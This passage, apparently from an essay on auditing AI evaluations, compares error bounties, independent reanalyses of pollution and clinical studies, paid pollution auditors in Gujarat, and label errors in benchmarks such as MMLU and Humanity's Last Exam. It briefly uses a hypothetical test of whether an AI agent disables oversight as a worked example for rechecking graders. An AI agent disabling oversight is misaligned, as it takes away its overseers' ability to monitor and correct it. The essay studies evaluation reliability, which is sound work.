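More generally, if *q* is the share of reports that are real, *v* the value of a caught error, *r* the reward and *c* the cost of checking a report, the bounty is worth running only when

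*q*(*v* − *r*) > *c*.

With the numbers above, *q* has to be more than 12.5%.

When only five reports are real, cancelling the rewards saves $5,000 but still leaves a loss of $25,000, because nearly all the cost comes from reading the reports. Ending payments therefore helps mainly if it deters people from sending bad reports, as curl's maintainers hoped it would.

The calculation assumes that a bad report takes as long to check as a good one. An obvious fabrication takes less time, but Stenberg noted in his October talk that better reports take longer to process. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw used to help because writing one took skill and effort, but AI models now write them easily. A demonstration still makes a report easier to check, but it no longer shows that a person has thought about the problem.

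*v* also matters, and it has been low for curl. As of May 2026, every vulnerability found in curl over the previous few years was of low or medium severity, and the last serious one dated from October 2023. Many recent reports rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Reporters have little reason to point this out, and Stenberg says they almost never understate a problem.

A small team will also run out of time before it runs out of money. Ten reports a day is 70 a week. If each took one person half a day, they would fill the working week of all seven people on curl's security team in 2025, leaving no time to write code. Any further reports would have to wait, and a report of a serious flaw might be stuck behind dozens of trivial ones.

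### Paying for errors in published research

In February 2024, the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues launched ERROR, a bounty programme for scientific papers. They started with highly cited work in psychology. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page gives the programme's budget as 250,000 Swiss francs over four years.

Unlike a software bounty, ERROR pays its reviewers even if they find nothing. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes the terms. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper's data, code and citations, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that increases with the severity of any errors. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project's staff choose the papers and have the final say on how severe an error is.

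ERROR's reviewers have less reason to exaggerate because they earn something for honestly reporting that a paper is sound. ERROR can also publish these reviews alongside those that find errors, so readers can see how many papers were checked as well as how many had errors.

The first review appeared in May 2024. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, examined a paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa that included a survey of earlier studies. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Poldrack checked 10% of the studies in the survey and found overlooked papers, values that Wessel had copied incorrectly and a coding mistake in a figure. None of these errors affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees check all the studies again, and they found more mistakes but made new ones. Nature reports that Wessel used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that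 his dataset still contained at least one error.

A later review had more serious consequences. In January 2025, ERROR announced that Will Lowe had found a major error in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues that linked police use of lethal force to racial bias in the surrounding region. The error affected a core conclusion, and ERROR recommended a correction. Hehman and colleagues accepted the criticism publicly and graciously.

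Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* that the project had published four reviews by July 2025, and that Hehman's was the only paper with a major error. That is a rate of one in four, but with so few papers the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 70%. The authors had also all agreed to the check, and people who doubt their own work are probably less likely to agree.

Getting that agreement has been one of ERROR's main difficulties. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers but had agreement for only 17. Most authors never replied. Some no longer had the data, and others said they couldn't legally share it. Reviewers were also hard to find, because they need technical skill and no ties to the authors. Many of the best candidates are junior researchers who might damage their careers by criticising senior ones. ERROR planned to publish 100 reviews in four years. At a steady pace it would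 have published about 35 by July 2025.

Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that their two main goals are to find out how common errors are and whether paying people to look for them is worth the cost. Four reviews are too few to answer either question. A little evidence suggests that payment attracts people who wouldn't otherwise look for errors. Before he helped to found ERROR, Ruben Arslan put up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his own papers. It brought in one submission, which led to a published correction, and he then decided to offer money. Arslan adds in *Bug Bounty Program* that he got more corrections by annoying people with his work.

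### Paying for errors in evaluation data

Most AI bounties reward people for defeating a model's safeguards, which tests the product rather than the evaluation. But the organisers of at least one AI benchmark, a set of very difficult academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam, ran a bounty for errors in the questions and answers. The ERROR team applied for funding to extend its checks to AI research, but had no decision when Nature's article appeared.

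In most software bounties, the organisation that pays also decides how serious the flaw is. An evaluator who both paid for errors and judged their severity would have a reason to call them minor, to save money and to protect a published result. ERROR leaves the decision to someone other than the authors, which seems better suited to evaluations.

The evaluator would also have to pay reviewers enough for their reading time. The invented test of whether an agent disables oversight had 200 transcripts. If each took 15 minutes to read, one reviewer would need 50 hours. ERROR's maximum basic fee of 1,000 francs would then come to 20 francs an hour, and many real transcripts take far longer to read.

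## Reviewers with a stake outside AI

A bounty gives people a reason to find errors, but many other reviewers have a reason to find none, because the company they are checking hired them and can hire someone else next year. These reviewers may find too few errors, while reviewers who gain by overturning a result may exaggerate small faults or pick a method that makes the result disappear. AI also has reviewers with a stake. Companies audit tests that score their own models, and researchers at the company Cohere criticised a leaderboard that ranks its models. But there is older and better evidence from air pollution and medicine.

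### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 a Harvard team led by Douglas Dockery published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. After the team adjusted for smoking, age and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The team linked the extra deaths to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. Two years later, a study of American Cancer Society data on about 550,000 people found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities.

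In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists then demanded the data. Critics suspected that smoking or lack of exercise explained some of the deaths, or that a few years of pollution readings were a poor measure of long-term exposure. But the researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis instead. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). This made it hard for either the regulator or the industry to dismiss the result as the other's work.

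The institute appointed a panel of nine experts, none of whom had worked on either study. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. In choosing among them, the panel considered whether applicants had worked closely with the original researchers, helped write the EPA's review of the science or done research meant to promote a position on the limits. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski.

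The institute's panel included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had published criticisms of this kind of research. Employees of Mobil, General Motors and the American Lung Association sat on a separate advisory board, which commented on the plan and early progress but did none of the analysis. Interested parties could therefore raise their doubts without controlling how Krewski's team tested them.

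The institute also presented the plan for public comment in April 1998, soon after the parties had agreed how the team would get the data. Publishing a plan first matters because one dataset allows many reasonable analyses. Suppose that pollution raises the death rate, and that a critic can analyse the data in ten ways, each with a 10% chance of missing the effect. If the ten chances were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one analysis missed it, and the critic could publish only that one. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the real chance would be lower, but readers who don't know what else the critic tried can't correct for that selection. Krewski's team did add and drop some analyses, depending on what the data allowed.

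### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first checked random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study. In the Six Cities data, they found that a programming error had cut short the follow-up of some participants and lost about 1% of the total observation time, mostly in two of the cleaner cities. When they repeated the original calculation, they got a 28% increase in deaths, close to the published 26%.

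The American Cancer Society study had larger errors. Its researchers had accidentally left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths of women. Including them made pollution look slightly more dangerous, so the demand for the data strengthened a result that industry disliked. However, the society had already noticed the programming errors behind these omissions before the audit.

Krewski's team could not check some of the data. Harvard's original air-quality database no longer existed, and the team found no record from the time of why the researchers had discarded some readings. No raw pollution records were available for the American Cancer Society study. The team built a new set of pollution figures from EPA databases and got essentially the same results.

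The team then tried other methods, and most made little difference. But when it accounted for the decline in pollution during the Six Cities study, the estimated increase in deaths fell from 32% to 16%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 32%. (The 32% comes from a different statistical method than the 28%.) In the American Cancer Society data, the link between fine particles and deaths also weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. Neither result shows that the original researchers made a mistake, since their methods were defensible too.

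With the same data, an industry consultant could have truthfully reported that a better measure of exposure halves the effect, and Dockery's team that the effect was 28% rather than 26%. The institute published both results. It concluded that the link between pollution and deaths was real but more than one pollutant might be responsible. Its reviewers added that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

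Later work supported the main finding. The review *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality* lists results from three successive follow-ups of the Six Cities participants, the last running to 2009. The death rate was 13%, 16% and 14% higher for each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. These follow-ups studied the same people, so they share any problem with how the original team chose them. A 2017 study avoided that by using records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. It also linked fine particles to higher mortality, even below the legal limit, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

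Neutral reviewers can still share the blind spots of their field. In the 1990s, the Health Effects Institute organised a similar reanalysis of studies that compare daily pollution with daily deaths. According to the institute, investigators at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada did not identify problems in the statistical model used by most such studies until 2002.

### The dispute over open-data rules

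The Six Cities reanalysis took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to the report in July 2000. It didn't delay regulation, because the EPA had already set its new limits and the institute timed the work to inform the next review of them. The later dispute was over whether the EPA should rely on studies whose data outsiders couldn't get.

In 2018, the EPA proposed a rule that would have required public data for every study behind its policies. Pollution limits can cost companies a great deal, and people who have to pay for a limit have a fair claim to check the calculation behind it. The EPA said the rule would increase confidence in its decisions, according to Chemistry World. Andrew Wheeler, who then led the agency, rejected the charge that the rule would weaken the science and told The Washington Times (2021) that people who hadn't read the rule were repeating that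 charge.

Opponents replied that many health studies could never meet the requirement, because their data include medical records. Williams reports in *Proposed EPA "Transparency" Rule Criticized* that critics at a public hearing said the proposal would gut rules that protect human health. The environmental group EDF, in *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books*, called the final version an "unlawful roadblock" and pointed out that privacy law would sometimes forbid releasing the data.

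The charge of obstruction has some merit, because under the 2018 proposal a company could have got a study set aside without finding anything wrong with it. The EPA might have had to ignore Six Cities because its participants' records were confidential, even though the study had held up in a three-year reanalysis by a team that its critics helped to oversee. That reanalysis showed that outsiders can check confidential data thoroughly under restricted access. A rule that required independent reanalysis of important studies, and kept existing limits in place in the meantime, would have met the main argument for openness with much smaller drawbacks.

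The EPA finished a milder version in January 2021. It gave preference to studies with available data when the agency assessed how harm increases with exposure, according to Williams's *EPA Finalizes Much-Criticized "Transparency" Rule*. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Non-GHG Emission Standards with GHG Co-Benefits* says the agency claimed authority under a law that lets departments regulate their own internal business. A federal judge struck the rule down on February 1, less than four weeks later, so nobody learned whether it would have exposed any errors.

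The dispute returned in another form in May 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to follow what he called "Gold Standard Science". EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) describes how the agency is carrying out the order. The principles include transparency and science "without conflicts of interest", in the words of an earlier EPA report (2026). These aims can conflict because the people most eager to reanalyse open data often have a stake in the result.

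In a public comment supporting the 2018 proposal, Enstrom (2018) cited his own earlier reanalysis of data on American Cancer Society participants, which found no robust link between fine particles and deaths. Krewski's team had found an 18% difference using the same group. Enstrom wrote that nobody had identified errors in his reanalysis. But two analyses can disagree without either containing a mistake, since researchers must choose which people, pollution readings and adjustments to use. Rechecking the arithmetic won't settle such a disagreement. It would help more if both sides agreed on those choices before seeing the results.

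### Reanalyses of clinical trials

Ebrahim and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched the medical literature for studies that reanalyzed the patient-level data of a published trial to test the same hypothesis. They found only 37. The search covered everything since 1966, according to Science News' *Clinical trial reanalyses may alter who should get treated*.

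Thirteen of the 37 (35%) reached a different conclusion about who should be treated:

| Change in conclusion | Reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Treat more patients | 9 |
| Treat different patients | 3 |
| Treat fewer patients | 1 |

The 35% measures how often conclusions changed, not how often the original trials were wrong. Eighteen of the reanalyses used a different statistical approach from the original, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently, so many of the changes may reflect a defensible choice rather than a caught error. John Ioannidis of Stanford, who worked on the study, said in Oncology News' *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say Stanford researchers* that a different conclusion doesn't show that the original trial was biased.

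Researchers also have more reason to publish a reanalysis that changes the original conclusion than one that confirms it. Suppose they published every reanalysis that reached a new conclusion but only half of those that confirmed the original. The 24 published confirmations would then represent 48 in total, and the true rate of changed conclusions would be 21%. Ioannidis criticised the culture that rewards scientists only for novel or unexpected results. That culture gives even reviewers with no financial interest a stake in finding too many errors.

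The direction of the changes is also suspicious. If reanalyses were equally likely to favour more treatment or less, a split as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time. Most of these reanalyses involved people connected to the original trial, some of whom may have wanted the treatment to succeed. The split could also arise without bias if researchers mostly reanalyse trials that found no benefit, since a new conclusion about such a trial can hardly recommend less treatment.

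Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent authors. Vedak (2014), in *Conclusions can change following reanalysis of randomized clinical trial data*, reports that independence made no statistically significant difference to how often the conclusion changed. A difference would have been hard to detect with only five independent reanalyses. If three of them had changed the conclusion, against ten of the other 32, the rates would have been 60% and 31%, and the difference still wouldn't have been significant.

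Of the five independent teams, two used public data, two got the data by asking, and Ebrahim and colleagues couldn't tell how the fifth got its data. Their search covered almost half a century of medical publishing and found only two independent reanalyses that clearly relied on public data. Few trials had public data for most of that time, but the result still suggests that in medicine, as in open-source software, release alone brings few reviewers.

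### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is much stronger evidence that reviewers find too little when the reviewed party pays them, because economists have tested this in a randomised experiment. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

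The system already required audit teams to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But hardly anyone checked the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking the measurements properly cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements and making up the numbers.

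The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them in the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
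- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at some of the factories in the old system, which revealed how truthful the ordinary audits were. The clearest sign of cheating was the number of readings just below the legal limit. For particles in the air, these are the shares of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

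| Factories | Auditors' readings | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system cut that gap to about five points.

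In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the difference wasn't due to honest auditors joining the new system. This suggests that an outside reviewer's reputation and qualifications are a poor guide to what they will report about an AI evaluation when the developer is paying them.

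Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was about half as large. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, since mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

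### Which safeguards did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

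Some separate evidence supports two of the parts. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more truthfully in the old system after the engineers repeated one of their readings there, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes at the time could explain some of the effect.

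Random rechecks work well because an auditor can't tell which readings are safe to falsify. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all of them. The people doing the rechecks must be independent too. Duflo and colleagues used colleges that would never audit these factories, but warned that the colleges might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

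The design of the bonus also matters. Duflo and colleagues paid auditors for agreeing with a second measurement. If they had paid for each violation, auditors would have had a reason to report too many violations instead of too few.

Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, according to J-PAL. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the factories nor the regulator's staff can choose them, and the factories pay a fixed price. The original experiment cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,300.

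Random rechecks would be easier for AI evaluations than for pollution tests, because a transcript doesn't change between the first reading and the second. In the hypothetical test of whether an agent disables oversight, someone with no stake in the result could reread a random 20% of both the marked and the unmarked runs, about 40 transcripts. This could expose a bias toward marking too many runs or too few, and would take ten hours at 15 minutes per transcript.

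## Wrong answers in published test questions

Questions with official answers are the easiest evaluation material to recheck, because a reader can judge them without rerunning a model or working through a long transcript. AI researchers have published such questions for years, and outsiders have found many wrong official answers. They disagree widely about how many there are, and several of the people who counted had a stake in the total.

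### Ten older test sets

A test set is the part of a dataset that researchers keep out of training and use to measure a model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports the first systematic count of label errors across many test sets. The ten test sets in the study contained photographs, drawings, sound clips and written text, and each item had an official label such as "tiger".

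Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so the team first used software to find items that might be mislabeled. The software trained a model on part of the data, used it to label the rest, and repeated this until every item had a prediction from a model that hadn't trained on it. A picture officially labeled "tiger" was suspect if the model rated "cheetah" much more likely. The software also estimated how many labels in each set were wrong and flagged that many items, starting with the least plausible labels.

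Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at each flagged item. They could choose the official label, the software's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted an item as a label error if fewer than three of the five chose the official label. In the two largest sets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the items the software flagged. The confirmed share ranged from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for the sound clips in AudioSet. Confirmed errors made up an average of 3.3% of each test set, and 10% of the worst one. These error rates are minimums because nobody checked the items the software hadn't flagged.

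Finding a bad label was easier than replacing it. In ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 official labels but agreed on the software's alternative for only 1,428. In the other cases, they thought both labels fitted, thought neither did, or couldn't agree.

Northcutt and colleagues compared model rankings before and after correcting the labels on two test sets, and found no change on either. More errors could have changed the rankings, because large models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. On the mislabelled pictures, they did better than small models by the original labels but worse by the corrected ones. If the share of mislabelled pictures in ImageNet had been 6% higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

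This count came nine years after the ImageNet pictures were first used, in 2012, though other researchers had already reported some of the faults. Northcutt and Athalye were affiliated with Cleanlab, which shares its name with the software they used, and a long list of errors was good publicity for Cleanlab. The Mechanical Turk workers did not stand to gain from a long list, and the team published its corrections so anyone could inspect them.

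### MMLU and its virology questions

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that became a standard measure of language models after its publication in 2021. Students had collected its questions from free online sources. In two separate reports in 2023, three people pointed out errors in the test. The first systematic count came a year later in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), for which 14 experts rechecked 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject, or 5,700 in total. The rechecked set is known as MMLU-Redux.

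For every question, the experts checked in order whether the question was clear, whether the answer options were clear, and whether exactly one option was correct and matched the official answer. Where they could, they also traced the question to its original source. Many faults were copying mistakes. For example, the last line of one long question had become option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. In a formal logic question, the official answer was (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C, and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C was counted as wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

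More than 9% of the rechecked questions had an error. The experts took 100 questions from every subject, regardless of its size. Adjusting for the subjects' real sizes gives a lower estimate of 6.49% for the whole of MMLU.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions. One official answer recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The experts' count is slightly inconsistent, since the paper gives the share of virology questions with a wrong official answer as 30% in one place and 33% in another.

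The experts also disagreed among themselves. Three of them independently checked five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For virology it was 0.67. If each expert judged 57% of the questions faulty, two of them would agree on about 51% by chance, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean they agreed on about 84%. They would therefore have disagreed on roughly one question in six about whether it had any fault.

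Virology matters for safety because evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus. The ten models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on the original questions, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Anyone who relied on the original scores would have thought these models knew much less virology than they did. MMLU tests textbook knowledge, which is only a small part of what a dangerous project would need, but underestimating a model is the kind of mistake a safety evaluator should worry about most.

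Gema and colleagues also stress that the rankings changed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th in virology to joint first once the experts had removed the faulty questions. That rise is less impressive than it sounds, because only 43 virology questions had no errors and the models ranked first and fifth got 40 and 39 of them right.

Another example from Gema and colleagues is probably a mistake. In human sexuality, GPT-4 scored 91% on all the questions and 43% on the ones without errors, and they present the drop as an effect of label errors. But even if GPT-4 had been marked correct on every faulty question, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to produce those two scores, and even in virology only 57% were. Something else must have differed between the two runs, such as how the evaluators prompted the model or read its answers. A reader can find this problem with simple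 arithmetic because the data and scores are public.

Label errors can also reveal contamination. A model that has memorised the test will often choose the official answer even when it is wrong, which a model that works out the answer should rarely do. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, and Gema and colleagues suggest memorisation as a reason. That is plausible for formal logic, but many of the faulty law questions don't specify which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will usually give the official answer without having seen the test.

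The answers that experts suggested in MMLU-Redux, a separate dataset, did not replace the official ones in MMLU. In January 2026, researchers were still citing scores above 90% on MMLU as evidence that it had become too easy for models. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 95%, so a model that scores above 90% may be getting little wrong except the faulty questions.

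### How Humanity's Last Exam was written and reviewed

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI created a harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026) describes how it was built. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

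Contributors submitted each question with an official answer and an explanation, and several leading models then tried to answer it. The organisers accepted a short-answer question only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 accepted questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and then organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to spot models that had learned the public ones.

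The reviewers did not have to confirm that the official answer was right. The organisers explain that many questions were too specialised for this, so reviewers focused on whether a question followed the guidelines. The organisers' preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives a five-minute limit for reviewers.

This was risky because the first filter is more likely to pass questions whose official answers are wrong. If the models answer such a question correctly, the filter counts them as having failed and lets the question through. In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) blames this selection rule for the errors that outsiders later found.

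A small share of wrong official answers among the submissions can become a large share among the questions that pass the filter. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models never gave that answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The real figures are unknown, partly because contributors could change a question and try again, but the calculation shows why a test built this way needs its answers checked more than an ordinary exam does.

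A later clean-up step may have had the same effect. The organisers looked for questions that models got wrong from memory but right with a web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. If an official answer contradicted the published evidence, a model with web search would tend to give the published answer and be marked wrong, so the question would stay in the test.

### The bounty and the audits

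The organisers released the questions in January 2025 and then ran a bounty for label errors and mistakes in question wording. They checked each report by hand and, where appropriate, consulted the question's author. This gave authors a say in the verdict, even though they had a reason to defend questions that could earn them money and co-authorship of the paper.

The public set shrank in the same period, from the 3,000 questions reported in an early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) to 2,500 now. Not all of the missing 500 had wrong answers, since the organisers also removed questions that were easy to look up.

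Before release, the organisers had also checked a sample of questions more closely. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve the questions in full, and discussed any objections with the students and the question writers until everyone agreed. After the first round, they removed or revised questions with similar problems across the whole set. They then repeated the process on a new sample and found a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set.

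The Nature paper reports 200 questions per sample, while the preprint reports 300. Neither size gives exactly 15.4%, because 31 out of 200 is 15.5% and 46 out of 300 is 15.3%, so the organisers probably weighted the results or left some questions out. For a simple random sample of 200, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 21%. If 15.4% is right, experts would dispute the answers to about 385 of the 2,500 public questions.

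### FutureHouse's 29%

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published a much higher estimate in July 2025, six months after the release. It had noticed errors while testing one of its agents on the chemistry and biology questions.

FutureHouse audited the 321 questions in those subjects that had no images, about an eighth of the public set. Its literature-search agent, Crow, looked for published evidence on each official answer, and independent human specialists then reviewed questions. According to Ríos, peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on how the reader interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share more exactly at 29% and reports that FutureHouse released a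 smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

FutureHouse had two reasons to welcome a high error estimate. The audit advertised its agent, Crow, and because Crow relies on published papers, it will score badly on a test whose official answers contradict them. The audit also judged answers by the literature, a standard that suited Crow. However, FutureHouse put the interpretive 20% in a separate category. Counting those questions as faulty would have raised its estimate to about 50%.

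By September 2025, the organisers had revised their preprint and added their own review. They asked several experts to check a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. They gave three reasons why this differed from FutureHouse's figure.

The first was that a single reviewer can easily be wrong about a very specialised question. In several cases, only one expert knew of the fact or decades-old paper that showed the official answer was right. When the organisers counted every question that at least one expert objected to, their rate rose from 18% to 25%. That rise accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

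It also gives a rough false-alarm rate for individual experts. If the final verdicts were right, 28% of the questions that drew an objection were sound. The formula for many reviewers also applies to false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 3% of sound questions, about 9% of sound questions will draw at least one objection. An evaluator that publishes its data and accepts every complaint will therefore make more wrong corrections as the number of reviewers grows.

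The organisers' second reason was that some questions come from contributors' own laboratory work, so outsiders may not find the answers in published papers. This may be true, but the test's answers are supposed to be "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an outsider can't verify an answer that depends on an unpublished experiment. The organisers' reason also doesn't explain cases where published papers contradict the answer, unless the papers are wrong.

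Their third reason was that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for the best answer overall. That could explain some of the disputed cases, but only 24% of the whole test is multiple-choice.

The organisers were not neutral either, since they were judging their own test and wanted it to succeed. But both they and FutureHouse found problems with a large share of the official answers. Even by the organisers' figure of 18%, more than one in six official answers in these subjects failed review. The test had already been through expert review and two audits by then, and probably the bounty too.

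### Alibaba's revised version

In February 2026, 13 months after the release, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a two-stage check of all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official one. Alibaba's own experts then judged only 668 questions usable as they stood.

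In the second stage, two independent groups of experts proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The team marked the remaining 689 as uncertain, often because deciding would take rare expertise or because experts disagreed. The team tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question from another field could be labelled uncertain without being wrong.

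Only 27% of the questions came through unchanged, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the other 73% had wrong answers. Some repairs may have fixed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. A better estimate comes from the scores of the eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested on both versions. Their accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the rest of the questions contributed nothing to the rise, then

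share of faulty questions ≈ overall gain ÷ gain on faulty questions.

The midpoints of the ranges give 8.5 ÷ 35, or about 24%, and the extremes give 18% and 33%. This is a rough calculation, because leaving out the uncertain questions may also have changed the average score.

The estimates now differ by almost a factor of five, and much of the difference comes from what each team counted:

| Who checked | Which questions | What counted against a question | Share |
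|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Sample of the whole public set | Objection that survived discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Objection that survived discussion | 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Any expert's objection | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology without images | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Not approved without changes | 73% |

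Alibaba, as a reviewer, also has a stake in the results, because its Qwen team worked on the check and makes models that compete on tests like this one. A revision that raised every model's score by the same amount wouldn't help Qwen against its rivals, so the question is whether Qwen's models gained more than the others.

Some of the evidence about which answers to doubt, and some of the suggested repairs, came from AI models. Zhai and colleagues treat the large gains on corrected questions as a sign that the corrections were right, but if the experts leaned towards answers that several models agreed on, scores would rise even where all the models shared a mistake. A fairer test would give a sample of the changed questions to specialists who had seen neither the models' answers nor the original ones.

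### A fault that checking answers would miss

TruthfulQA is closer to a safety evaluation than these academic tests because it measures whether a model tends to repeat common falsehoods. In its multiple-choice form, the model must pick the true statement from a list that also contains popular misconceptions. Outsiders showed that simple rules could pick the right option without using the question.

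Suppose a test question asks what happens to chewing gum when you swallow it, and the options are "It stays in your stomach for seven years", "It blocks your intestines", "It sticks to your heart" and "It passes through you". The three wrong options are alarming and the correct one is dull, which is noticeable even without reading the question. If the same pattern runs through the whole test, a program that always picks the dullest option will get a high score without any knowledge of the subjects. Even a rule that only eliminates two of the wrong options would double the score of random guessing, from 25% to 50%.

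An expert who checked the official answers one by one could approve them all and miss the problem, because it lies in the pattern across the options. To find it, someone has to look at many questions together and try to score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. This requires only the published questions and answers. It is the same approach as running an agent that returns nothing on τ-bench, and test makers could easily try it themselves before release.

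TruthfulQA responded with a new version of its multiple-choice test. This fixed the test for later users but didn't correct the scores that developers had already published. Because the answer options changed, someone would have to rerun every old model to correct those scores.

### Why the old questions stay in use

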